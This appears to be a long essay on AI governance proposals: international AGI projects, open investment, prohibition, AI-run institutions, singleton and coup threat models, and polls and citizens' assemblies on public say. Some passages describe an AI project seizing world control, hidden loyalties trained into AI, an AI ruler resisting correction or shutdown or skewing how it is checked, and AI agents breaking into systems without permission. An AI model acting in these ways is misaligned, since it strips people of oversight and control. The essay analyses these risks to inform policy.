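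Under the plan, the United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which goals to give the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. The United States would therefore need at least five other founders to agree to a major decision, but no decision could pass without its support. The plan limits American power but gives others little chance to lead. MacAskill thinks this much American control is necessary to get the United States to join.

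Votes alone could not stop the United States from seizing the project once it had succeeded. MacAskill therefore wants half of the data centres to be outside the country and the leaders of every founding state to have access to off-switches. The project would also encrypt its models and split them among the founders, so that using them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. But a founder that could switch everything off by itself could blackmail the others. Bostrom suggests a version in which data centres stop only if a set number of countries withhold a regular signal.

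Countries that stayed outside the project but stopped training frontier models would receive cheap access to AI, trade in AI products, a promise to respect their sovereignty and a share of the profits. The project would set aside 10% of its equity for all cooperating countries, half divided equally and half by population. Countries that refused to stop would lose all trade related to AI. China could join later, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. The project would then depend on Taiwanese chips without giving Taiwan a founder's vote.

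An international project would be better than a purely American one at preventing one country from taking over, but it would also be slower and more vulnerable to spies, since more governments would have access. A reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* objected that several governments might find it almost impossible to keep the technology from spreading, and that this alone could make the plan undesirable. MacAskill's scheme of divided models is a possible answer, but he doesn't know whether it is technically feasible.

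### Open global investment

Bostrom's proposal requires fewer new institutions. One or more companies would build transformative AI under a host government's safety rules, and people and governments anywhere, including in rival states, could buy shares. This resembles the existing system. Bostrom offers the model for comparison with the others and is not strongly convinced that it is the best.

Bostrom expects wide ownership to protect the project. If influential people in many countries hold shares, they have reason to oppose any government that tries to seize the company. A Chinese investor would profit from American success, which might slightly weaken the motive to race or commit sabotage. He doesn't expect this to persuade China to give up its own projects, because the United States might still refuse to sell it the best systems.

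He also argues that ownership through shares would be less unequal than ownership through an American government project. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Global share ownership probably scores between 0.90 and 0.92, and taxes on the profits would spread the gains further.

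The comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure how small a group could hold control, which matters to anyone worried about rule by a few. In the American project, about 170 million people would hold half the votes. The richest 1% of the world, or about 80 million people, own almost half of its wealth and probably more than half of its shares, so they could outvote everyone else if votes came with shares. An even smaller group could hold control if some shares carried extra votes. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote and founders' shares carry a thousand. If founders held 1% of the shares on those terms, they would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom gives the numbers only as an illustration and would prefer both votes and profits to be widely distributed.

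Checks on the company would come mainly from the host government, which could forbid a product or stop development until the company met safety standards. But Bostrom also wants the government to promise never to nationalise the company, and he wants the company to place data centres abroad so that the government would find it difficult to seize. These measures would reassure investors but also help a dangerous company resist the government. He thinks events could move too fast for ordinary regulation, and that officials might have to work inside the company and make decisions with its managers. The outcome would then depend heavily on the character of a few people, much as it would in a government project.

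### Prohibition until safety and consent

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, instead calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It has over 133,000 signatories, according to Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026). Unlike the treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, which appears permanent, this ban would end once its conditions were met.

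Someone would have to judge whether the prohibition's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support, had been met. Researchers disagree widely about extinction, so the judge would have to decide how much dissent a consensus allows. A government could measure public support by referendum, poll or citizens' assembly, but these might give different results. AI might also manipulate public opinion. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, and suggest that consent might count only if the person had help from an equally capable adviser. This is a reason to settle, before such systems exist, how the public will decide on the prohibition.

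In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre wants to forbid AI systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy. He would allow systems with only one or two of these features, though those with two would need careful control. AlphaGo, for example, plays the board game Go better than any person but can do nothing else. In the section *Engineering the future*, he argues that researchers could meanwhile use such tools to achieve nearly everything people hope for from superintelligence, though cures would take longer. Governments could tax AI companies, invest some of the revenue in the companies' shares and pay everyone dividends.

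Aguirre thinks waiting has a large advantage because almost everyone can still enjoy superintelligence later if developers find a safe way to build it. Humanity could still benefit after a fifty-year wait, but most people alive today would die before it ended, so the argument is much stronger for a wait of five or ten years.

A rival that ignored the ban could gain a decisive advantage if it kept control of its system. Aguirre replies that a race between the United States and China only determines "which nation superintelligence gets first". That is a good reason not to race if he is right that nobody could control the result, but someone who thinks China has a fair chance of controlling it will want more than a promise that China will obey the ban. Aguirre therefore proposes a public programme on the scale of the Apollo moon landings to develop mathematical proofs that software has certain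 properties, such as a working off-switch, and chips with built-in security, which could help governments enforce limits on computing power. OpenAI's founders pointed out that building superintelligence becomes cheaper every year, so a ban that relied on limiting computing power would probably become harder to enforce over time.

### Decisions handed to AI

All of these plans leave people to choose the AI's goals. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should instead work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown closer together, and act where those wishes agree. This would prevent the builders from imposing their opinions, and it would allow for moral progress. An AI that had followed the actual wishes of the Romans might have preserved slavery forever.

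Nobody knows whether people's improved wishes would agree about anything important, or how much their wishes could be improved before they became different people. Humans also couldn't check the answer. If the AI concluded that everyone would, on reflection, want to live underground, people would have to either trust it or overrule it based on the wishes it claimed to have corrected. The AI's builders would also still have to choose whose wishes to include and how to extrapolate them. Yudkowsky himself later advised against trying this with the first such system.

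Rost examines a more modest idea, a superintelligence with a limited role in government. It might monitor existential risks or verify treaties, while ordinary governments did everything else. People could suspend or replace it, and would have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that it honestly tries to do its job, and applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research:

| Test | Problem for a superintelligence | Could people fix it? |
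|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't judge reasons they can't understand | Needs new political theory |
| Freedom from domination | People may be unable to resist it, even if it never harms them | Needs new political theory |
| Limited scope | Each success tempts governments to give it more to do | Perhaps, with better institutions |
| Resilience | Everyone depends on one system that might fail | Perhaps, with several AIs that check one another |
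| Accountability | Overseers can't tell whether it did well | Depends on technical progress |
| Correction | It might resist changes or being switched off | Depends on technical progress |

Rost classes the first four problems as structural because they would persist however developers built the system. They would also be hard to contain. Every check on a superintelligence depends on people's ability to judge its work, so the checks would weaken together. With a central bank, if one check is weak, the others still work. Even if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can see whether prices are stable and appoint a new governor.

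The tests come from democratic theory, so a ruler far cleverer than its citizens might be bound to fail them. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results, which shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not that good government must pass them all. People would still need some way to check whether the ruler was keeping its promises, and Rost points out that the ruler might influence the measures they used. The case for giving an AI a limited role is therefore strongest where results are easy to check, such as counting warheads, and weakest where the AI would have to decide what counts as a good result.

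### One centre of power or many

Central control is dangerous because it could become permanent control of the whole world. Bostrom's name for a world with a single highest decision-maker is a singleton. It could be a world government, a dictator or an AI, as long as it can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains how an AI project might become one without anyone planning it:

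1. The project's board decides whose orders its AI obeys.
2. The AI sets off an intelligence explosion and becomes a superintelligence before anyone else has one.
3. It can then automate the economy, build an army and disarm other states, perhaps without bloodshed.
4. The board decides whether everyone else gets any power back.

This depends on a fast intelligence explosion that stays within one project. If progress were slower or rivals kept up, the board would control a valuable product but would not have the power to govern the world. Forethought thinks a private company is less likely than a state to gain that power, because the company's government could take it over first.

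A group inside the project could also seize power from its own government. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that this could happen even in an established democracy. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects. A leader could replace soldiers and civil servants, who may refuse an order, with AI that obeys only that leader. Someone could also train a hidden loyalty into AI that the army later adopts, or a few insiders could keep the best systems for planning and hacking to themselves.

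Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit their AI systems for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier. Forethought adds that AI should refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. These measures require fairly few resources, and a country could adopt them under any of the six proposals. But they work best with several suppliers and several branches of government, so they are hardest to apply in a single secret project.

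Sharing control among countries reduces the danger of a coup but leaves other countries out. If the United States and China agreed to restrict superintelligence, they might keep the best systems for themselves and use their power over chips to stop anyone else from building one. Countries such as Brazil and Nigeria would then have to accept whatever those two governments offered. Critics have made a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, because it lets five states keep their bombs while the others promise never to build any. The same objection applies to MacAskill's project, and he concedes that its membership would be unjust to most of the world's population.

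Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly by the number of people it would represent. Moving from one ruler to a coalition of 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while moving from several hundred million to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. These ratios are a reasonable measure of the variety of opinions represented, but a poor measure of fairness to those left out. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. A global democracy might therefore choose an autocrat, although support of nearly a third inside the coalition is not very reassuring either.

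Leaving the technology to many competing developers avoids a single ruler but makes accidents more likely. If each developer had, hypothetically, a 2% chance of releasing a system that kills everyone, ten developers would pose a total risk of about 18%, assuming their failures were independent. Competition could also raise each developer's risk, because a company that stops to test its system may lose to one that doesn't. If each developer's risk doubled to 4%, the total would be about a third. Bostrom therefore allows for a version of his model with only one company, in which the government would obstruct competitors or merge them into the chosen company.

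Suppose also that a single project has a 10% chance of ending in tyranny. Choosing one developer over ten then cuts the risk of extinction by at least 16 percentage points but adds a 10% risk of tyranny. Someone who thinks most lives under tyranny are still worth living should accept that trade, unless the tyranny would last forever and deprive humanity of most of its future. Nobody knows the real probabilities, so it makes sense to look for arrangements that reduce both risks. Forethought suggests giving one country a clear lead while dividing power among several companies within it, or giving the lead to a coalition whose members watch one another.

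### Making early arrangements temporary

Any mistake in these arrangements would be more harmful if it were locked in. A law today lasts only as long as enough people are willing to enforce it, but a superintelligence might enforce one indefinitely. Forethought therefore recommends that any major new institution expire unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued in a letter to James Madison that every constitution should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. Forethought suggests that the limit could be an amount of computation instead of a number of years, since a great deal might happen in a month with AI.

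Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join an organisation that the United States dominated. MacAskill's draft treaty would similarly require a permanent settlement within five years of the arrival of transformative AI or by 2045, whichever came first. People could then use advanced AI to help design a better government than anyone can design now.

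Forethought would keep each country's share of the votes fixed in the meantime, because if votes followed population, a country could win control by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares would become less fair as real populations changed, which is another reason to renegotiate them.

An expiry date on authority is useful only if someone can enforce it. Rost recalls the dictators of the Roman Republic, who received full authority in an emergency for at most six months. Cincinnatus won his war and resigned after sixteen days. He had little more power than the society around him, which expected him to go and could punish him if he stayed. A project with a superintelligence might be so powerful that no one could punish it for keeping control after its term ended. The members of Intelsat had bargaining power because they could build their own satellites, and several did. Off-switches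 under foreign control are meant to preserve some of that bargaining power.

### What a small group should do with such power

If a few people did gain control, Forethought would want them to leave the largest questions open, such as who owns the resources of space and what rights AI systems should have. They could also return power to others, for instance by giving the models to elected leaders. Before the outcome is clear, they should promise other countries a share of the wealth and respect for their sovereignty. A guaranteed 80% of an enormous gain is worth as much on average as an 80% chance of all of it, and is much better for anyone who benefits less from each additional amount of wealth.

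Bostrom and colleagues would ask those who lead the transition to satisfy at least every aim that takes almost no resources, including a good income for every person and decent treatment of animals and digital minds. Bostrom observes that if many investors became unimaginably rich, one slightly generous person among them could provide for all of humanity. With a single winner, everyone else would depend on that winner's generosity. If each winner independently had a 10% chance of giving nothing, for example, everyone else would be left with nothing 10% of the time with one winner, but only 0.1% of the time with three. Even generous winners, however, could not satisfy everyone who wanted a say in how the world was run.

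Such promises are worth most while other countries can still enforce them. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply chips or the machines that make them, and new factories take years to build. Forethought expects these countries to have real bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion, when chips limit its speed. They would probably lose most of that power once the leading project could make its own chips.

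## What polls and citizens' assemblies show about a public role

In a November interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper told Dario Amodei that nobody had voted for the massive change AI would bring, and asked who had elected Amodei and Sam Altman. "No one, no one, honestly no one," Amodei replied. He said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. The conservative news site Townhall (2026) quotes the exchange and argues that nobody should have elected them, because voters can't see far enough ahead to choose the future.

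### Whether the public should decide

Bostrom and colleagues argued that everyone who bears the risk of a singularity should share the gains, and it seems just as fair that they should have a say in the decision. People normally expect anyone who puts their lives in danger to ask them first, or at least to answer to a government they can vote out.

A second argument is that engineers' expertise in training models gives them no special knowledge of whether a much longer life is worth a one-in-ten risk of extinction, or how much comfort would make up for losing skilled work. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who helps design citizens' assemblies, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that experts often overlook this. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement, "We Must Act Now", that called on economists, policymakers and technology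 leaders to steer AI. It mentioned society only as a beneficiary. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* adds that there is a practical reason to involve the public, because people may turn against AI if nobody consults them.

Townhall argues, on the other side, that most people can't imagine much beyond what already exists and tend to feel fear more strongly than other emotions, so a society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing. It adds that a vote can make a decision legitimate even if the decision is bad, and that companies already answer to the public through a market where useful products make money and bad risks lose it.

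The argument about markets works for a bad telephone, because people can refuse to buy it, but not for a product that endangers people who aren't customers. If the product causes human extinction, no customers will be left to punish the company. The public could also vote on superintelligence without having to vote on every new app. Townhall accepts that democracy belongs wherever people decide who holds power and how far that power reaches. A machine that might take the most important decisions away from humans seems to be such a case.

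A more serious doubt is whether the public is competent to decide, since few voters could say how a company trains a model or what would make one dangerous. But experts have forecast AI's progress badly, and most politicians know little more about AI than voters do. The public's lack of knowledge is a reason to give people time and evidence before they decide, through a citizens' assembly rather than a snap referendum.

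But deliberation takes months, and a dangerous model might require a decision within hours. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and later judge whether they had acted legitimately. For example, it might set rules in the spring for when officials may shut down a data centre, and examine in the autumn whether they had followed them.

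Majorities can also harm minorities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a five-year delay benefits each of seven healthy people by 1 unit and harms each of three people with a disease that AI might cure by 5 units. The seven would win the vote, although the delay does 15 units of harm and 7 of good. Constitutions protect some interests from majority votes, but it isn't obvious what right a dying person has to an early launch, or what right a healthy person has to prevent it.

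### How fast Americans want AI to develop

In late September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 American adults about AI. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), 64% said AI in the United States was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

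People rated each of these aims separately, so someone could call both human control and competition with China very important without saying which they would put first. A government would face that choice if slowing down might let China take the lead.

Other pollsters have found similar majorities. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said in February that the pace was too fast, 19% said it was about right, 2% said it was too slow, and 16% were not sure. Such opinions predate the events of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that in 2023, 72% of 1,001 voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, paid for that poll.

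Party loyalty may now be changing these opinions. In a YouGov (2026) poll at the turn of May and June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reports 82% and 59% in a YouGov poll from early October. The gap between the parties grew from 5 points to 23 in four months. The October poll covered only registered voters, which may explain part of the change. But President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, and some Republicans may have followed him while some Democrats moved the other way, which would mean that many people's views on the speed of AI depend more on who shares those views than on AI itself.

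### Slowing, pausing and banning

A majority that thinks AI is moving too fast may not agree on what to do about it. Two pollsters asked Americans about this within ten days of each other in September:

| What AI companies should do | CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Quinnipiac University, 1,202 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Stop development | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
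| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

In the first poll, 55% wanted to stop or slow down, compared with 77% in the second. The margins of error were 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. Most of it is probably due to the wording. CBS asked about the speed of AI research and development in general. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", and its options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". Stopping until someone has checked for danger sounds temporary and sensible, while stopping with no stated end might mean giving up AI for good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found optimism about scientific advances, and people would lose those advances if AI development stopped permanently.

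Support for a pause is higher still when people don't have to choose it over a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which later that year published the Statement on Superintelligence, asked American adults about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause in the development of advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. The two figures total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Those positions can be consistent, since a government could pause development now and allow it slowly later. But because of this overlap, the first figure doesn't measure how many people prefer a pause to a slowdown.

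In another 2023 YouGov poll, the AI Policy Institute asked Americans whether regulation should aim to actively prevent AI "superintelligence", and 63% agreed while 16% disagreed. Both organisations campaign for caution, and their questions come closer to proposing a ban than any that CBS or Quinnipiac asked. A question that mentioned possible cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease might have produced a smaller majority.

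Roughly one American in eight wants development to stop outright, and three in ten want it to stop until someone can evaluate its safety. In polls with sympathetic sponsors, about six in ten support a pause or a ban on the most powerful systems. A politician could truthfully cite any of these numbers. Slowing down is the most popular option in both September polls.

### Other countries, and the experts

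British opinion looks similar. In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for Control AI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence. In that poll, 60% would outlaw developing AI smarter than people, and 87% would make developers prove their systems are safe before release.

But Americans and Britons are a small part of humanity, and people in some other countries worry less. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. In the median country, 34% were more concerned, 16% were more excited and 42% felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans. Pew did not ask how fast companies should build superintelligence, but its results give a reason not to assume that a worldwide vote would have the same outcome as an American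 one.

Experts are also more hopeful than the public. In another Pew study from 2025, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. AI Impacts' respondents were also far more evenly split than the public over the pace of AI, though the newer survey Sandle reported suggests this gap has narrowed.

Knowing more about AI may not be why experts worry less about it than the public does. They also chose to work on it, earn their living from it and are unlikely to be the first to lose their jobs to it. Using AI doesn't seem to remove the worry. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that about half of all Americans were worried about AI, as were 48% of those who used it every day. In Pew's comparison, experts and the public were about equally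 likely to fear that the government would regulate AI too little.

### Whom people trust to decide

People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want to set its speed themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, respondents ranked international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, with technology companies fourth. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans likewise trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry.

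Americans have little confidence in the institutions that now make decisions about AI. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trusted businesses a lot or somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% the year before. In May, two-thirds told CBS News (2026) that government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party was better at handling it.

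These polls don't show that people who distrust both companies and politicians would favor a citizens' assembly. An assembly might appeal to them, but many might prefer a panel of scientists. Polls also record what people think before they have heard the arguments. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, notes that polls give only a broad indication of how the public would judge particular proposals. To learn more, someone has to put a proposal to people and give them time to discuss it.

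### What companies asked the public

AI companies have tried this several times. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, invited about 1,000 Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Participants could suggest rules and vote on one another's. They agreed on most things, for example that a chatbot should tell the truth and not be racist. They split over whether it should put the common good before individual liberty, so the researchers left out rules on which groups of participants disagreed.

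About half of the public's principles overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written for Claude. The public's version put more emphasis on balanced information and the needs of disabled people. Landemore reports that a model Anthropic trained on the public's version gave less biased answers in some areas than one trained on the company's own rules. This suggests that public advice can improve a system as well as make it more legitimate.

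The exercise had little lasting effect. Anthropic later added a principle on respect for disability rights to Claude's constitution and credited the exercise. But it again relied on a small internal team for the new constitution it published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts.

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of consulting the public. One team asked some 500 Americans how a chatbot should answer hard personal questions, including one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Many participants on both sides of politics wanted it to help her work out what mattered to her instead of telling her what to do. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI later surveyed about a thousand people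 around the world on the rules for its models' behaviour, and changed some of the rules as a result.

Meta has run the largest deliberations. In 2022, nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discussed bullying in virtual reality in small online groups. Two later forums, each with more than 1,000 people, discussed questions such as whether chatbots should tell users they are machines and how long companies should keep their data. In 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they used AI for and what they hoped it would do. But these were interviews, so the users didn't hear one another's reasons.

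The companies chose every question in these exercises and could ignore the answers. People could say how a chatbot should talk about abortion, but not whether the company should build its successor. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, summarises a warning from Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam, who studied online consultations by the Obama administration and in Singapore. Such platforms can attract many participants without giving them real influence, unless an institution has committed to acting on what they say.

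### Assemblies that governments act on

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers to ask for help with fraudulent online ads, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. From the volunteers, it picked a representative group of about 450 people, who met online in groups of about ten. Most wanted platforms to verify advertisers' identities and to share liability for losses caused by ads from advertisers they had not verified. In July, the legislature passed a fraud law that included both kinds of duty.

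This is the clearest case of a deliberation on AI that changed what companies had to do, but it was a relatively easy one. Hardly anyone in Taiwan defends fraud, the harm was already visible, and the legislature could impose the remedy on any platform that wanted to sell advertisements there. None of this is true of superintelligence, whose dangers are uncertain and whose developers mostly work in other countries.

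Ireland used a citizens' assembly for a more divisive subject, abortion. In 2017 the assembly recommended legalising it, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum, which gave the proposal authority. In France, 150 citizens chosen by lot drew up measures against climate change in 2019 and 2020, and President Macron promised to pass them on unaltered. He only partly kept that promise, and the members later gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for its response.

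Campaigners want similar assemblies on AI at a global level. Patel and Wilson (2025) reported in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* that people were already setting up a permanent global assembly, although it would deal with climate change first. The Collective Intelligence Project has held Global Dialogues, online consultations that each involve about a thousand people from dozens of countries. In 2025, many participants said they trusted chatbots more than their elected representatives. This suggests that demand for a public role won't arise everywhere by itself, though it isn't permission to hand government to AI.

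The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign by a coalition of research and civic groups, wants to make public deliberation part of international AI governance. It published its main report in July 2026, when governments met in Geneva for the first United Nations Global Dialogue on AI. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) hoped the Dialogue would turn the findings of a new scientific panel into guidance for policymakers. The campaign then sent recommendations for the next meeting. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies. It was therefore still working on the method and had no verdict from those communities on how fast AI should develop.

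### The race as a stag hunt

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang, who was Taiwan's digital minister at the time of the assembly on fraud, argue that a global assembly of ordinary citizens could help rivals slow down together. They distinguish two races, one among American companies and one between the United States and China. The companies can use the second race to excuse the first, since any of them can argue that China will win if they slow down.

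Many people describe such a race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Only an authority that could punish both would then stop them. Landemore and Tang think the race is closer to a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them could leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. They would all prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if he thinks someone else will.

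Here is an example with invented numbers, which give the value of each result to one company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the rival slows down. Slowing down is worth 4p to the company on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so the company should slow down if p is greater than two-thirds. Both companies slowing down is a stable result, and so is both racing. Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other.

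A company with several rivals needs to trust each of them very highly before it should slow down. Suppose it has five rivals, any one of which can spoil the slowdown, and thinks each has an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all five keep their promises is then only 59%, so the company should race. If its confidence in each rose to 95%, the chance would be 77%, and it should slow down. A small increase in trust can therefore change what every company does, without anyone forcing them.

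Landemore and Tang say that this assurance needs two things, the first of which is verification. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and these evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace. But the companies hire the evaluators and define the risk levels they judge against, so Landemore and Tang doubt that their reports could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, raises the same worry in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), pointing out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they check. The promises also cover only two American companies, so Beijing could learn about those companies from the evaluators, but Washington would learn nothing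 about Chinese ones.

The second requirement is a witness everyone finds credible. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments. American or Chinese officials might dismiss a report from an inspector appointed by the other country's government, but they could not so easily claim that a thousand people drawn by lot from all over the world were working for the other side.

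### Whether the hunters want the stag

The proposal assumes that both governments would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing alone were worth 5 in the table instead of 3, the company would do better by racing no matter what its rival did, and assurances wouldn't help. Trump seems to see the race this way, since Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". China's position is less clear. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition", but it was partly responding to Amodei's call to keep restricting the country's access to advanced chips. A government might reject a slowdown that keeps it in second place but accept one on equal terms. Amodei writes that democratic countries can't slow down by more than their lead over China, a condition that gives Beijing little reason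 to help.

Which game the two sides are playing depends on how dangerous they believe the race is. Suppose victory would be worth 5, but racing to get it carried a 30% chance of a catastrophe worth 0. The expected value of racing would then be 3.5, less than the 4 from a shared slowdown, and the two sides would again be in a stag hunt. A leader who thinks the warnings are exaggerated has no reason to discount victory in this way. An assembly could still be useful, though in a different way from a witness, if its members heard the evidence and persuaded such leaders, or their voters, that the danger was real.

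### Authority, agenda and enforcement

Nobody would have elected the members of a global assembly either. Their claim to authority would be that everyone had the same chance of a seat, and nobody could buy one or campaign for it. In a true lottery for 1,000 seats, about 42 would go to Americans and about 170 to Chinese citizens. The United States Senate seems unlikely to accept the decisions of such an assembly, and Chinese members might be afraid to contradict their government even in a secret ballot. Giving more seats to the countries that build AI would make the assembly more acceptable to them, but the rest of the world would have less reason to trust it.

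A citizens' assembly would need less authority to act as a witness than to rule, because it wouldn't have to give orders as long as both sides believed it. Like everyone else, its members would have to rely on inspectors to tell whether a data centre was running a secret training project. The assembly might choose the inspectors, set the thresholds that companies now set for themselves, and question both sides in public. Governments would still have to let the inspectors in.

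Landemore's own plan would begin with the companies using their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do, which could produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss the draft online. National assemblies, and then a global one, would confirm, amend or replace it. She wants the United Nations to convene the last stage so that the companies don't end up controlling the process they started.

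Whoever writes the questions could influence the result, as the difference between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls shows. Under this plan, the companies would write them at the stage that sets the starting point for all the others. Landemore recognises that the companies' models would also distort the summaries. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with surveys from 88 countries. It found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society. She would report results by region and have people check the models' reasoning later. That should help, but people discussing a draft tend to focus on what is in it and may never notice a question that the models left out.

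An assembly's members also depend on the experts who brief them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *World Citizen Assembly about AI*, encourages scientists who worry about AI safety to appear on television or popular video channels so that members will think of them when requesting speakers. The post recommends full transparency, and it is reasonable for experts to want to be heard, but AI companies could use the same tactic with far larger budgets. Letting each side choose some of the witnesses and publishing everything the members hear would at least make such efforts visible.

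Enforcement is the hardest problem. Landemore compares her global constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners have invoked for decades. She admits that many signatories violate the Declaration every day, and a norm that gains force over decades may come too late for an intelligence explosion that lasts a year. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. But these sanctions would depend on the countries that design and make chips, including the United States, so they would be a weak threat against the US government.

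*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a smaller body with more power. A hundred Americans chosen by lot would train for three months and then serve for two years. They would select three constitutions for AI models from drafts by companies, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. The federal government would then buy only models that followed one of the three. No company would have to comply, but few would want to lose the government's business, and other large customers might adopt the same standard. The idea would work within one country and without a treaty. However, it would influence how models behave, not how fast companies improve them, and it would put no pressure on a Chinese company that sold nothing to the federal government.

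Experience with climate change suggests that a global assembly on AI would need allies. In 2021, a hundred people chosen by lot discussed how humanity could address the climate crisis fairly and effectively. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) concluded that institutions don't carry out citizens' proposals without outside pressure, for example from social movements and the media. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* goes further and argues that researchers pay too much attention to temporary assemblies and too little to lasting democratic publics. A government can ignore an assembly's report with little political risk once the members have gone home, whereas a party or trade union that took up the same demands would still be there at the next election. Most Americans already tell pollsters that they want AI to slow down, but the polls don't show how many would change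 their vote to get it.

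## Attempts by companies and governments to steer in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into computer systems without permission, and both companies and governments tried to slow or control AI development. A few of their measures were legally binding, but most were unenforceable promises.

| Attempt | What it could compel | Who could check | Who had a say | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
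| Anthropic's revised scaling policy (February) | Nothing outside the company | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic paused some training in August anyway |
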